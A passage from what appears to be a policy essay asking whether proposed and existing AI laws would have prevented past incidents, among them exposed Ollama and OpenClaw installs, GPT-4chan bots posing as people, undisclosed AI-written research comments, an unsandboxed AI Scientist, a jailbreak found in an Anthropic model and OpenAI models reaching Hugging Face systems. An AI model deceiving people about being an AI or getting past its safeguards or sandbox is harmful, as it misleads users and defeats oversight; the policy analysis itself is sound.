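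A court might well read it more narrowly. The bill describes a precursor as something that "could lead to" superintelligence, and nobody seriously thinks that a five-minute training loop on one processor could. Automating some experiments also falls short of automating the whole process of AI research. But a student deciding whether to upload a project can't count on a narrow reading when the penalty is prison. The sponsors could mostly solve this problem by limiting the precursor ban to systems that are also powerful by some other measure, and by exempting people who only possess or study an existing model.

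The definition of superintelligence needs similar care. Stan describes it as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors' summary also includes systems that only *match* human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some current models arguably already fit this broader definition.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly builds better AI. Its effect on small projects would again depend on whether it covered only labs that automate their research or anyone who automates an experiment.

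### Which of the earlier harms these laws would have prevented

The Cyber Resilience Act would probably have helped most with Ollama. Ollama sells hosted models alongside its free program, so it probably counts as a manufacturer. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to make their products secure by default and protect them against unauthorised access, which would put pressure on Ollama to add the password that users have wanted since 2023. Manufacturers will also have to tell users about a flaw once a fix is available, with short delays allowed for good reasons. Ollama's quiet repair of the memory leak would be hard to defend under this rule. The regulation can't protect owners who never install the update.

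The regulation would have done much less for OpenClaw. When O'Reilly found the unprotected installations in January 2026, OpenClaw was one person's free project, so the regulation would not have covered it. A steward would need a security policy but would not have to meet the manufacturers' standard for safe defaults, so the sandbox could stay off by default. The people who put password-stealing programs on ClawHub were already breaking computer-crime laws.

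GPT-4chan is the case where the AI Act might have made a difference. The Act's transparency rules now require systems that interact directly with people, including open-source ones, to make clear that they are AI. Kilcher's bots posted as if they were people. If forum posts count as direct interaction, this would have been illegal in the EU under those rules, though an authority would first have had to identify who ran an anonymous account. The Act wouldn't have stopped him from publishing the model, because GPT-J, the model he fine-tuned, took only about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train.

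The Zurich researchers also hid that an AI had written their comments, but they could argue that they qualify for the research exemption because they built their system solely for scientific research. The exemption was meant to protect laboratory work, and it would be a poor result if it excused an experiment on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

No law discussed here would have required Sakana AI to put The AI Scientist in a proper sandbox, Karpathy to add a warning to autoresearch, or the developers of Evo 2 and RFdiffusion3 to assess their risks. The proposed ban might reach a biology model that helped to design weapons, since Roll Call lists that ability among the precursors, but the AI Act's compute test excludes such models and the state laws apply only from 10²⁶ operations of training compute.

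The state laws would have done little to prevent the frontier labs' own failures. Anthropic already had a safety framework and outside testers when Amazon found the jailbreak in Fable 5. California's SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. If such an event counts as a critical safety incident, California requires a report within 15 days, and New York will require one within 72 hours. A prompt report can help other companies protect themselves, but it comes after the damage. The proposed pause could have prevented both incidents by stopping the models' development, but that would also have prevented everything useful that people did with them.
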